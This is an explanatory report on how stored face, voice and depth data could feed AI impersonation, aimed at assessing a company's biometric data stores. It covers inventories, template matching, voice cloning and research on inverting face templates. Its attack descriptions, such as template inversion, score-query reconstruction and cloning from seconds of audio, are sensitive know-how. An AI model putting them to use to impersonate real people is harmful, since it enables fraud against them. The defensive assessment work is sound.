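# Consumer face, voice and depth data as material for AI impersonation

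## How face, voice and depth data could feed impersonation

*Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (ISO/IEC, 2022), the international standard for biometric terms, defines biometric recognition as the automated recognition of people by their biological and behavioural characteristics. Phones use it to unlock, passport gates use it to compare a traveller with a document, and some banks use it to check a caller's voice. All of these systems must first collect face or voice data. So must many services that don't recognise anyone, such as video calls, voice messaging and apps that let shoppers try on spectacles.

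Generative impersonation means using a generative model, a program that learns from many examples to produce new images, video or speech, to make something that passes as a particular real person. The worry is that a thief could copy faces or voices that a company keeps for some ordinary purpose, then use them to make fakes of its customers saying things they never said. How realistic this threat is depends a good deal on the form in which the company keeps the data and on which person or system the fake has to fool.

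### Samples, templates and depth scans

The original capture, such as a selfie or a voice recording, is a biometric sample. Recognition systems mostly compare data derived from the sample. According to *Biometric recognition*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, an algorithm extracts features from the sample, often as a string of numbers, and those numbers become a biometric template once the system stores them for later comparison. Enrolment creates the template and ties it to a person. The numbers "do not visually resemble the characteristics they describe", but a stolen template can still be harmful, at least for faces.

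A template computed from speech is often called a voiceprint. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (Gerstner, 2026), a paper from the US National Security Agency, describes the usual procedure, in which a known user supplies a reference clip, a neural network turns it into an embedding (a list of numbers), and later clips go through the same network for comparison. Forensic specialists dislike the term voiceprint. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the term suggests a fixed mark like a fingerprint, whereas a person produces the voice anew with every utterance, and the embedding also picks up recording conditions.

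A depth scan is also a sample, but it records the shape of the face as distances from a sensor to each point. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, an iPhone makes one by projecting thousands of infrared dots onto the face and reading them back as a depth map, and it also takes a flat infrared image. A protected part of the phone's processor then turns both into the mathematical representation that serves as the template. Depth helps distinguish a face from a picture of one because, as Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* points out, prints and ordinary digital photographs lack it. A depth map alone is difficult for an impersonator to use because it records geometry but no colour or skin texture.

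One store can hold several of these at once. The ICO gives the example of a rental company whose customers upload a scan of their driving licence and a new photo of themselves for software to compare. The company then has two samples per customer, and two sets of extracted features for at least as long as the comparison takes. It may delete all four afterwards or none. The ICO adds that a sample can itself serve as the stored reference. An assessor who learns only that a firm "uses face recognition" therefore does not know whether it keeps pictures, numbers or both.

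### How a system compares two templates

The common measure is cosine similarity. Treat each template as an arrow whose coordinates are the numbers in the list, and measure how closely the two arrows point the same way:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom divides out the lengths of the arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

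In a two-number example, the enrolled user's template is (0.6, 0.8). All three templates in this example have length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. A new capture of (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 to the enrolled template, and another of (−0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. If the match threshold, the score above which the system accepts two templates as the same person, is 0.5, the system accepts the first capture and rejects the second. Real templates work the same way but have more entries. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested six speaker-recognition models whose embeddings ran from 192 to 512 numbers.

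Two captures of the same person never match exactly, because light, angle, mood and microphone all change. The threshold therefore has to tolerate some difference, so the system also accepts some strangers. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, if 10,000 strangers each try once against one person's template, the system accepts about 10 of them. The US standards institute, NIST, requires a rate of 1 in 10,000 or better in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which would let in about one. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone with Face ID below 1 in 1,000,000, and the phone requires a passcode after five failed attempts.

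Stricter face matching rejects more genuine users. In March 2026, the trade news site Biometric Update reported on NIST's ongoing comparison of face recognition algorithms, which uses a default false match rate of one in a million. At that setting, an algorithm slightly better than the middle of the field failed to match about 1.1% of image pairs showing the same person.

A similarity score can be interpreted only with the model that produced it and the threshold for a match. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's *Template Inversion Attack using Synthetic Face Images against Real Face Recognition Systems* reports that, for one widely studied face model on one public set of photographs, a threshold of 0.24 corresponds to a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The toy example's threshold of 0.5 would be far stricter there, but might be lax on another model.

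The false match rate also covers only people who present their own faces, which NIST calls zero-effort impostor attempts. NIST says the rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". A system can reject 9,999 strangers in 10,000 and still accept a good fake of the right person. Studies of fakes therefore report an attack success rate, the share of rebuilt or generated samples that a system accepts as the target at a stated threshold. Liveness detection is a separate defence that checks whether a live person is in front of the sensor, rather than a picture, a mask or an inserted video. Results from an experiment without liveness detection do not apply to a system that has it.

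### What voice cloning and face generation do

A voice-cloning model takes a short recording of a person and some text, and reads the text aloud in something like that person's voice. Another kind takes speech instead of text. Gerstner describes systems that keep one speaker's words and delivery but change the voice to someone else's. Neither kind needs much audio. Qwen (2026), Alibaba's model-building team, advertises cloning from three seconds, and *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) gives three to ten seconds as the usual range for current systems, so an ordinary voicemail greeting is long enough.

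In *No Way To Steal My Face*, a paper on protecting photos from AI face generation, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the process in two stages. The software extracts identity features from a reference photo, then feeds them into an image generator to produce a picture of the same person in a different scene. Some methods first adjust the generator on a small set of the person's photos, which takes computing power and care. Others use the reference photo without adjusting the generator, and these have become popular because they are quick and need little computing power. According to *Beyond Facial Consistency* (2026), a single face image can be enough, though such methods preserve the face better than clothing or general look.

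Similar methods are emerging for video. *AnyID* (2026) presents a generator that accepts face pictures, portraits or clips of a person and produces new video of them. Its developers say a single photo does not determine how somebody looks from the side or in motion, so they let users add auxiliary references to a main one. This suggests that ten varied images of a customer in a data store would be more useful to an impersonator than one passport-style shot, though one may be enough.

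### Three routes from a store to a fake

The direct way to impersonate someone with this data is to give their samples to a voice-cloning or face-generation model as references. This requires only the files, not an attack on the recognition system. A few seconds of speech or one photo can be enough, so nearly every sample in a typical data store is usable. It is less clear whether a leak gives an impersonator anything new, because faces are easy to photograph and many voices are already online. Under NIST's guidelines, biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets".

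Template inversion rebuilds a face image or a voice from a stored template, so it matters when the original samples are gone and only the template remains. In the studies, the attacker needs more than a copied file, typically some knowledge of the model that computed the template. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel show four faces they rebuilt this way, which scored 0.655 to 0.722 against the originals, well above the 0.24 threshold. Those four were chosen for a figure, so success across whole test sets is the better guide.

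The remaining route is to train a cloning model on a company's recordings, whether a thief does this or the company does. Cloning models can copy a stranger's voice from seconds of audio because training on an enormous number of other speakers has taught them how voices differ. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 100,000 hours of speech, and Qwen used more than 5 million hours in ten languages. One more store of recordings would add very little to general cloning ability. Even 10,000 hours would be about 0.2% of what Qwen used, and Qwen has released its models for anyone to download. The more serious concern is that a model might retain something of the particular people in its training data, so that somebody with access to the model but not the recordings could extract it.

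These routes call for different remedies. Deleting the original recordings closes the direct route from then on but leaves inversion possible. Encrypting templates doesn't protect selfies stored with them or a model the company has already trained on those selfies.

### Fooling a machine and fooling a person

A fake's ability to unlock an account is little indication of its ability to fool a person, and vice versa. To unlock an account, a fake has to push a similarity score over a threshold and pass any liveness check. To persuade a finance clerk or a grandmother, it has to sound or look right to someone who may know the person being impersonated well, may be in a hurry, and has usually been told a story to go with the voice. Guan and colleagues list both dangers, impersonation and attempts to spoof speaker-verification systems, in their ethics statement.

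The largest recent evidence on impersonation is for voices. Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of recordings of 100 public figures and said whether the same person was speaking. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same person, listeners answered "same person" 59% of the time. The rate was 69% for two real recordings of one person from different occasions, and 26% for real recordings of two different people of similar age, gender and accent group. The result for clones was therefore much closer to that for the real person than to that for a stranger. People are also poor at matching unfamiliar voices, and in 78% of the judgments the listener had not identified the speaker.

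Machine scores only partly predicted these judgments. The best of eleven models accounted for 61% of the explainable variation, and a model with a 12% error rate at telling speakers apart agreed with listeners about as well as models with error rates under 2%. When the software rated a synthetic recording as very similar to the reference, listeners accepted it less often than they accepted real recordings with the same score. So a clone may well pass a software check but not convince a listener. The study is limited to American English, and nearly all its clones come from one commercial system. Its listeners also compared two clips with a beep in between, which is different from answering a phone call.

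Developers' own tests also show that machine similarity scores only loosely match listeners' judgments. Guan and colleagues scored five voice-cloning systems by machine similarity and had native speakers rate them. In English, their own system had the highest machine score but came third with the listeners, although the gaps at the top were within the margin of error. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of Qwen's model, found that eighteen objective measures ranked the systems differently from a listening test.

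Speaker-recognition models can also help detect cloned voices. Gerstner tested one that had not been trained on fake audio, using real recordings of 46 people and synthetic ones in their voices. Its similarity scores separated the two almost perfectly, with an average separation score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is complete separation. People are less dependable. Citing earlier listening experiments, Tang and Groh write that listeners cannot reliably identify modern voice clones as synthetic. Gerstner's result is not a success rate for a login system, because a clone can reliably score below the genuine speaker and still clear the system's threshold.

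An assessor therefore has to check which target the researchers tested for each attack figure. A 90% success rate against a face matcher may not help predict whether the person's colleagues would believe the picture.

### The order of the assessment

The assessor first takes an inventory of the data store, because every later step depends on whether it holds samples, templates, depth data or trained models, and companies often forget copies they hold. The assessor then judges what each kind of data reveals on its own, including what an attacker could rebuild from it. Next, the assessor compares the data with what is already public, since the risk may be small for a television presenter but large for someone who has never posted a video. Legal duties and penalties are assessed after that because they depend on what the data is and whom it describes. Safeguards come last, so that money goes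 to blocking the routes an attacker could use. Some safeguards may belong outside the data store, such as limits on what a copied face or voice can unlock.

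## Listing what is held, where and in what form

The inventory is a table with one row for each kind of data in each place it is held, so a selfie stored on a server and in a backup takes two rows. The columns give the type of data, whether it is a sample or a template, who holds it, how long they keep it, who else receives it, and which name or document identifies the person. The identifying information matters to an impersonator almost as much as the data does, because a face with no name attached is little help in impersonating someone to their bank.

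In *When a voice becomes data*, an October 2026 article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Yelovets asks whether an organisation can trace one person's voice from its arrival, through every system that handles it, to its deletion. Makers' documentation covers much of this for common products, but it describes how a product should work, and a company can fail to follow it.

### Phone face unlock

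According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, a phone with Face ID computes and compares face templates in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of its processor, and discards each face image once it has the template. It keeps the templates from enrolment and some from later unlocks, so that it can still recognise a user who grows a beard or changes their make-up. The templates from later unlocks expire after a limited number of matches. Apple says that none of this data leaves the phone, even in a backup.

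Matching on the device therefore means that the company receives neither the template nor the picture. A breach of Apple's servers would expose no Face ID templates. Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* (2025) explains that an app is told only whether the match succeeded, so a bank that lets customers log in with Face ID receives no face data from the login.

Storing Face ID data on the phone does not protect other copies of the same face. A bank whose app uses Face ID may have asked for a selfie and a picture of a passport when the customer opened the account, and those will be on its servers or a supplier's. Apple developed Face ID's matching networks on more than a billion images, including infrared and depth images from studies whose participants had consented. These are separate from customers' unlock scans, but a company with a research collection like that needs a row for it in its inventory.

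### What apps get from the depth camera

Apps can also use the Face ID camera. An app for trying on glasses, for example, can get a face mesh, a net of points that follows the surface of the face, and send it to the developer's servers. Gizmodo pointed out in 2017 that this is not the data Face ID uses and isn't good enough to unlock the phone. A mesh counts as a sample in the inventory, even though it is a list of numbers, because it measures the face directly and no recognition model has converted it into a form for comparing faces.

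Apple's licence agreement for developers defines Face Data broadly, to include meshes, facial maps and landmark coordinates, even those an app works out from an ordinary photo that the user uploads. Developers need the user's clear consent to collect any of this data and consent again to send it off the phone, and they may use it only for a specific function, such as showing users an image of themselves. Apple forbids them to use it for authentication or advertising, build profiles from it or pass it to data brokers. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* also require every app to have a privacy policy that explains how long it keeps data and how users can ask for deletion.

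These contract terms bind the developer, but Apple has no technical control over a mesh once it is on the developer's server. Enforcement was patchy at the start. MacRumors' *Privacy Advocates and Devs Raise Concerns About Third-Party App Access* (2017) reports that Apple approved an app called MeasureKit without a privacy policy and later called this an oversight. The developer explained the missing policy by saying that his app kept face data on the phone. Gizmodo, citing Reuters, added that Apple did not review an app's full code before launch. These reports are nine years old and Apple may well be stricter now, but an assessor should still ask each developer where the mesh goes instead of relying on the app store's rules.

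### Voice assistants

An assistant that recognises its owner by voice needs a template of that voice, and the two big assistants also keep recordings. When an Alexa device detects its wake word, it sends a recording of the request to the cloud, where Amazon also makes a text transcript, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. Reid (2025) reports in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent* that all recordings have gone to the cloud since 28 March 2025, when Amazon withdrew two privacy features.

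Alexa's optional voice ID is a voice template. Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) describes it as an acoustic model that Amazon builds from recordings of the user and updates over time. Because the model depends on saved recordings, a user who tells Amazon not to save them loses voice ID altogether, and one who has them deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months may find that it stops working. Echo devices with cameras offer a face version, visual ID, for which Amazon also keeps the enrolment images as well as the numbers derived from them until the user deletes them.

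For Alexa, the "who else receives it" column should separate voice recordings from identifiers. Amazon says that the makers of Alexa skills, which are add-on apps from other companies, do not receive voice recordings. A skill may receive a numeric identifier to tell household members apart, which by Amazon's description is a label rather than a template. Human reviewers also see a very small sample of interactions. Amazon may keep using systems it trained on a customer's data after it deletes the data, so those systems need their own row.

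For Voice Match, its equivalent of voice ID, Google creates the voice model on its servers and then stores it only on the user's devices. The recordings used to make the model are kept in the user's Google Account, so Google still holds material useful for voice cloning. The model expires after 12 months without use, but Google says the recordings remain. Turning Voice Match off deletes both, though a device has to be online for its copy of the model to be deleted.

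### Identity checks, photo archives and meetings

An identity check typically collects a selfie or a short selfie video and a picture of an identity document. Both the business that requests the check and the firm that carries it out may keep copies. Because the check is meant to attach a face to a legal name, every record includes the person's identity, which makes these stores more useful to a fraudster than most.

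Photo archives hold samples, often thousands of one person, taken over many years and from many angles. A service that groups pictures by face must also compute something like a template for each face it finds. Users who label these faces with names identify friends, relatives and children who may never have opened an account. Apple's definition of Face Data covers some of this material because it includes face measurements that an app derives from the user's photo library.

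Meeting transcription is easier to overlook because the customer sees only text. To label a transcript by speaker, software can use each participant's separate audio channel or compare voices. Comparing voices requires computing embeddings, which the service may delete when the meeting ends or keep. *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Zoom's transcription tool compares numeric profiles of each voice. The plaintiffs also allege that guests without accounts saw only a notice that the tool was on, and that a newer add-on passes speaker data to outside companies such as Salesforce and OpenAI. The claims are unproven, and "speaker data" could as easily mean names in a transcript as voiceprints. Useful questions for any transcription supplier are whether it computes embeddings, whether it keeps them after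 the meeting, and whether it treats guests differently.

Amazon says that when a user turns on enhanced features for calls between Alexa users, it decrypts the call in its cloud, processes it and encrypts it again, without keeping the audio or any information about the call's content. These calls still belong in the table, with "duration of the call" entered for how long the data is held.

### Features that copy the user on purpose

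Some products collect a person's face and voice in order to imitate them, with that person's permission. Google lets people make avatars of themselves in its Gemini assistant, its Flow video tool, YouTube and, since July 2026, its Vids editor. To enrol for the Gemini version, users look into the camera, move their head and read out numbers, as Android Authority (2026) reported in June. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* also specifies good light, a quiet room, no sunglasses and no other voices. The resulting recording is close to ideal reference material for a generator, which is why Google asks for it.

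Google keeps these recordings in the user's account until the user deletes them or leaves them unused for three years. Human reviewers may see them for safety purposes, and Google says it does not train its generative models on them except to address abuse or harm. The YouTube avatar is stored separately, with its own settings and its own three-year limit, according to Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar on YouTube*. Deleting the recordings in a Google Account therefore does not remove the face and voice held by YouTube. The Gemini version is available only to adults on a paid plan and is not offered in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, according to Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*.

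Apple keeps more of this data on the device. Its Vision Pro headset builds a Persona, a moving likeness for video calls, from images and 3D measurements of the face, head and upper body. Apple's *Persona & Privacy* (2025) says the source data stays on the headset, but the finished Persona may be stored on Apple's servers, encrypted so that Apple cannot read it, and for up to 30 days on the devices of people the user has called. Android Authority reports that Samsung's Galaxy XR headset has a comparable feature called Likeness. Apple's *Create a Personal Voice on Mac* describes a feature aimed at people who may lose the ability to speak, which makes a synthetic copy of the user's voice on the computer. The recordings also stay there unless the user chooses encrypted syncing through iCloud, according to Popular Science's *How to clone your voice on your iPhone or Mac*. The article adds that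 nobody will be able to impersonate the user with the synthetic voice. That can only be true of the feature itself, because other software could copy the same voice from a few seconds of a voicemail greeting.

OpenAI's Sora belongs in an inventory even though the app has been discontinued, because OpenAI may still hold its users' face data. According to iAfrica, users could scan their faces for AI videos and let other people use the likeness. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* also allowed them to upload photos of friends and family if they attested that those people had consented. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the end of the app and website and 24 September as the end of the API. OpenAI promises to delete the data permanently after any final period for users to export their videos, but it sets no date.

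### Why "we only store templates" may be wrong

A company can say in good faith that it keeps only templates and still have the original pictures or recordings, because the person answering is thinking of the main database. Unless the customer's own device computes the template, the company's server has to receive the picture or recording first. Copies can then remain in an upload folder, an error log or a nightly backup.

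Companies also have a good engineering reason to keep samples. Templates from one model cannot be compared with templates from another, so a company that upgrades its model must either recompute every template from the original samples or ask every customer to enrol again. Apple faced this choice with the iPhone X. Help Net Security's *How Apple's Face ID works, learns, and protects* quotes an early description in which the phone kept cropped, encrypted enrolment images so that it could run them through an updated network. Apple's *Face ID Security*, dated November 2017, lists only templates among the saved data and states that the phone discards enrolment images at once.

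Faults and disputes produce further copies. When the software rejects a genuine customer, someone has to look at the picture, and that person may work for a contractor. Face ID data is meant to stay on the phone, but Help Net Security reports that iPhone users could send Face ID diagnostic data to Apple's support service if they explicitly confirmed it.

To find these copies, a company can enrol a made-up customer, note the time, and then search every system, and ask every supplier, for files that appeared in the following hour. Reading the privacy policy won't reveal them. The inventory should record any picture the search finds that the policy does not mention.

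### An invented company

The example from here on is an invented firm that checks identities for online banks and rental companies. It has 200,000 customers, including 10,000 in Illinois, who are worth counting separately because the state has a law on biometric data. For each customer, it holds a selfie video, a face template of 512 numbers and 30 seconds of speech. It also holds a depth scan for each customer whose phone had a suitable sensor.

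Its managers believed that they stored "templates and some onboarding media". After a search, the inventory looks like this:

| Type of data | Sample or template | Who holds it | How long | Who else receives it | What identifies the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie video | Sample | The company, on rented cloud servers | Life of the account plus one year | Supplier of the liveness detection | Name, date of birth, document number |
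| Face template, 512 numbers | Template | The company's matching database | Life of the account | Nobody | Customer number |
| Speech, 30 seconds | Sample | The company, on rented cloud servers | Life of the account plus one year | Transcription supplier, which checks the words | Customer number |
| Depth scan, some customers | Sample | The company, on rented cloud servers | No limit set | Nobody | Customer number |
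| Stills from failed checks | Sample | A review contractor | 180 days, under the contractor's policy | The contractor's staff | Name and picture of the document |
| Backups of the company's own files | Both | A backup supplier | 90 days | Nobody | Everything above except the contractor's files |

Only one row lists templates alone. The company keeps the selfie video a year longer than the template, so after a customer closes an account, it still has the item more useful to an impersonator. The customer number in the last column offers little protection, because the company also holds the list that matches numbers to names and stores it in the same backups.

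The templates take up far less space than the speech recordings. If each number in a template takes four bytes, one template is about 2 kilobytes and all 200,000 come to about 410 megabytes, which fits on a small memory stick. The speech totals 6 million seconds, or roughly 1,667 hours, and takes up about 192 gigabytes at a common quality for speech (16,000 measurements a second, two bytes each). An alarm for unusually large transfers might therefore catch a thief copying the recordings but miss one copying every template.

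The depth scans are the weakest part of the table because nobody at the company can say how many there are or why it kept them after the check. Those that came from iPhones through Apple's developer tools are Face Data, which Apple does not let developers use for authentication. Before keeping any scans, the company should have settled with Apple whether a single check at sign-up counts as authentication.

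## Judging what a face template gives away

A company that keeps templates instead of photographs may still be storing recoverable faces, even if it believes it has removed them. Researchers have been turning stored features back into faces since at least 2003, and for some recognition models the current methods succeed nearly every time. Some rules nevertheless encourage companies to switch to templates. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) quotes Chinese measures of 2025 that bar organisations from storing raw face images, unless the law requires it or the person separately consents, and tell them to use extracted features instead.

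### What the attacker looks for

Write E for the recognition model, x for a face image and t for its template, so that t = E(x). An attacker who has t but not x looks for some image x̂ that satisfies

similarity(E(x̂), t) ≥ τ

where τ is the match threshold. This search is template inversion. The image x̂ doesn't have to be the photograph behind the template. It only has to score as the same person.

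An image can reach a recognition model's match threshold by exploiting that model's quirks, without looking much like the target. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) therefore compares each rebuilt face with the real one using a different recognition model from the one that produced the template. Many studies also report two success rates, one against the photo used to make the template and one against other photos of the same person. The rate for other photos better indicates the risk of impersonation, because another system the attacker targets will hold a different photo.

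A template discards most of the image. Shen, Gan and Xia use colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers, and templates of 512 numbers, so the template has one number for every 96 in the image. Many pictures must therefore share almost the same template, and nobody can recover the exact original, but an attacker doesn't need it. Suppose a picture had three pixels, with brightness 50, 30 and 20, and the template recorded only the differences between neighbours, 20 and 10. A picture with pixels 60, 40 and 30 would give the same template. An attacker who rebuilt that one would have the same picture, slightly brighter, and it would be just as useful.

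Face templates lose detail in a similar way. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023), in *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates by Learning Latent Space of a Generator*, looked at which parts of their rebuilt faces produced the match. The eyes mattered most, along with the nose and lips, while hair, skin texture and the general shape of the face often did not. A face generator can fill in the missing parts because it has learned from many photographs what hair and skin usually look like. The result is a plausible portrait with the target's features and the rest partly invented.

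An attacker can train a network to reconstruct a face from its template. Running public photographs through the recognition model produces the pairs of faces and templates needed for training, so the attacker needs none of the victims' photographs. Accurate recognition may make this easier, because a template that identifies someone reliably has to contain a lot of information about their face. Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024), in *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, found that the more accurate recognition models were more vulnerable.

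A template can also reveal personal traits without any picture. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) cites earlier work that extracted sex, age and race directly from the template's numbers.

### What each study gives the attacker

In the main experiments, the researchers computed the templates themselves from public photographs, then used them as a thief would. Their success rates therefore describe what happens after a theft, not how likely one is. Thefts do happen. In *DiffMI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) list several breaches of biometric systems, including one in 2019 at a supplier to banks, the UK police and defence firms.

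The attacker's access to the recognition model matters more than almost any other factor. In a white-box study the attacker knows the model's internal workings, while in a black-box study the attacker can only submit pictures and read the resulting templates. Black-box access is enough to collect the pairs of faces and templates described above. If a company uses a freely downloadable model, everyone has black-box access to it, and white-box access too if the download includes the model's parameters. If the model is private, anyone who can use the supplier's software or online service has black-box access.

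The remaining assumptions are easier to miss. Most studies assume that the whole template leaked. They also feed the rebuilt image straight into the recognition software instead of showing it to a camera. Studies differ in how strict a match they require, and most of those below use a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the rate NIST allows.

The test photographs matter too. LFW, the most common test set, has 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people collected from the internet. CelebA-HQ has sharp pictures of celebrities, and AgeDB has 16,488 pictures of 568 famous people at widely different ages. MOBIO is smaller, with 150 people, but they were recorded with mobile devices, so it is probably the closest of the four to the selfies an identity-checking company collects.

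### Reconstructions up to 2024

The first attempts to rebuild faces from the templates of modern recognition models produced small, blurred images. Zhmoginov and Sandler needed full knowledge of the model in 2016, but by 2018 Mai and colleagues needed only black-box access. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel later retested the better version of the 2018 method on templates from ArcFace, a widely used recognition model. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, ArcFace accepted 40% of the rebuilt faces on LFW and 15% on MOBIO. Other early methods searched for a matching face one target at a time, which took so much computing that a 2021 study by Vendrow and Vendrow tested only 20 images.

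Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel work at Idiap, a Swiss research institute whose group produced much of the evidence between 2022 and 2024. In a 2023 study, they connected templates to a ready-made generator of realistic, high-resolution faces and tested the attack under five sets of assumptions. In the easiest, the attacker had full (white-box) knowledge of ArcFace and attacked the same system, which accepted 87% of the rebuilt faces on LFW and 92% on MOBIO. When the attacker had black-box access to ArcFace and full knowledge of another model, the rates were 77% and 82%.

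In the hardest case, the template came from one model, the target system used another, and the attacker didn't know the internal workings of either. Attacks succeeded 28% to 67% of the time on LFW and 54% to 75% of the time on MOBIO, depending on the models. The LFW figures are less reassuring given that, at the same threshold, the target models matched only 73% to 88% of pairs of real photographs of the same person.

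Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's method sometimes failed altogether, including on some older people and people with dark skin. They attribute this to biases in the data behind the recognition model, the generator and their own network. An assessor should not treat these failures as protection for those customers, because Wang and colleagues later tested their own method on older people and people from racial minorities, in groups of 20, and found success rates at most 1.3 percentage points below the average.

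#### Part of a template

In *Face Reconstruction from Partially Leaked Facial Embeddings* (2024), Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested whether an attacker could rebuild a face from part of a template. The attacker had white-box knowledge of the face recognition model and knew which positions in the template had leaked. With a random 20% of an ArcFace template, about 102 of its 512 numbers, 87% of the rebuilt faces matched the original person on the LFW dataset at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. With 10%, about half matched. On the AgeDB dataset, the rates were 48% and 12%.

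The numbers in a template evidently record much of the same information. A company might split each template between two servers so that a break-in at one exposes only half. In this study, half a template was enough for 96% success on LFW and 81% on AgeDB, so the split would give very little protection against an attacker who had the model.

#### Scores without a template

Some attackers may be able to reconstruct a face without stealing its template. In *Darker than Black-Box*, Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues (2021) rebuilt faces using only the similarity scores that a recognition system returned. Their method makes small changes to a picture and keeps those that raise the score.

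The method needs a system that answers a large number of queries with fine-grained scores, not a plain yes or no. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) reports that a later version takes about 40,000 queries per face, or roughly 11 hours at one query a second. The resulting pictures may be more likely to pass the software's check than to convince a person. Face ID gives an app only a yes or no and asks for the passcode after five failures, so the method can't work there. An online service that returns exact scores to its business customers without counting the queries is more exposed. An inventory of the company's data will not reveal this exposure because no stored file is involved, so the assessor has to ask about it separately.

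### Generators that take a template as input

For years, an attacker who wanted to reconstruct a face from its template had to train a large network for each recognition model or run a long search for each face. Much of that work is now unnecessary because some generators that make new pictures of a person from a reference photo use a face template to represent the person.

The template normally comes from the user's photo, but a stolen one works just as well if the same recognition model computed it. Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel used a generator that its developers had trained on 42 million face images to produce realistic faces from the templates of a single recognition model, so inverting that model's templates is the generator's normal function.

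A generator built to rebuild faces from one recognition model's templates can't initially use templates from another. The number at a given position in a template has no shared meaning between models, even those trained by the same method, because they start from different random values and learn from different photographs. The Idiap researchers therefore added a translation step, which they could fit with black-box access to the victim's model. Their rebuilt faces beat those of earlier methods across six recognition models and the MOBIO, LFW and AgeDB datasets, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

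Han and colleagues measured how much depends on the translation. They took templates of 1,000 CelebA-HQ images from six recognition models, generated five faces from each template, and had four other models check the results at a false match rate of 1 in 100. Without translation, the checking models accepted 5% to 8% of the faces on average. With it they accepted 68% to 84%. Four of the six models were privacy-preserving designs that disguise the picture before recognition, and they did about as badly as the ordinary ones, with one partial exception at 68%. Those designs hide the image but do not protect the template. (Han and colleagues also tried templates with protection of their own, which is a separate question.)

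Others have already trained generators on millions of faces, which is the demanding part of the work, and published them. Inverting a template gets easier as generators improve, even if the template leaked years ago. An attacker can run a 2026 method on a template copied in 2018, when the best reconstructed faces were blurry, if the recognition model is still available.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

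Wang and colleagues' method, DiffMI, also relies on a ready-made face generator, but one that was not trained on templates. It generates many random faces, picks those whose templates are closest to the stolen one, and adjusts them step by step to bring their templates closer still. In the main tests, the attacker had white-box knowledge. The researchers attacked four recognition models, two of them designed to resist inversion, using 1,000 photos each from LFW and CelebA-HQ.

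Averaged over the four models as checkers, 75% to 95% of comparisons with other photos of the target matched. The models designed to resist inversion did no better than the rest, and FaceNet, the oldest of the four, was the most resistant. These rates somewhat overstate the attack's success because Wang and colleagues set each threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common. The Idiap group's figures for ArcFace on LFW suggest that this point lies between 1% and 2.4% false matches, at least ten times as many as a 1-in-1,000 threshold allows.

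DiffMI takes between 98 and 256 seconds per face, so one processor would need at least seven months to invert 200,000 templates. That is no obstacle to a thief with only a few targets. Without knowledge of the recognition model's internals, DiffMI needs far more queries. On one of the models designed to resist inversion, ArcFace could recognise 40% of the people from their reconstructed faces after 20,000 queries each.

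*CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) assumes black-box access. Its network predicts the appearance of the eyes, nose and mouth from the template, then uses those predictions to guide the generator. On LFW, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, ArcFace accepted 99% of the faces rebuilt from its own templates when they were compared with the original photo, and 82% when they were compared with other photos of the same person.

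The same paper's results show why differences in percentages mean more within one study than across studies. On LFW, the Idiap group's 2023 method scored 95% against the original photo in this paper's tests, but the group itself had reported 77%.

Shen, Gan and Xia objected that earlier rebuilt faces fooled the software but looked wrong to people. Their method, LBFTI, generates the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin separately and assembles them. The attacker again had black-box access to the model that computed the templates.

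### Whether other systems accept the face

A fraudster may want to use the rebuilt face at a company other than the one that lost the template. LBFTI's results show how much whether this works depends on the other company's system and the photo it holds. The table gives the share of faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates that each model accepted at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Model checking the face | LFW, original photo | LFW, other photos | AgeDB, original photo | AgeDB, other photos |
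|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (attacked) | 99.9% | 95.1% | 99.1% | 33.0% |
| ElasticFace | 99.4% | 94.1% | 85.7% | 24.9% |
| MagFace | 98.3% | 89.5% | 85.6% | 24.2% |
| FaceNet | 80.7% | 59.5% | 57.0% | 14.3% |
| AdaFace | 86.0% | 74.8% | 45.9% | 8.3% |

The rebuilt faces transfer well on LFW. On AgeDB, where the other photos may show the person decades older or younger, two thirds fail to match even on the model under attack. By comparison, ArcFace matched 98% of pairs of real AgeDB photos of the same person in the Idiap group's tests, at the same false match rate and under a protocol with 30-year age gaps. The test protocols differ, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The rebuilt face preserves how the person looked in one picture better than it preserves the features that identify them at other ages.

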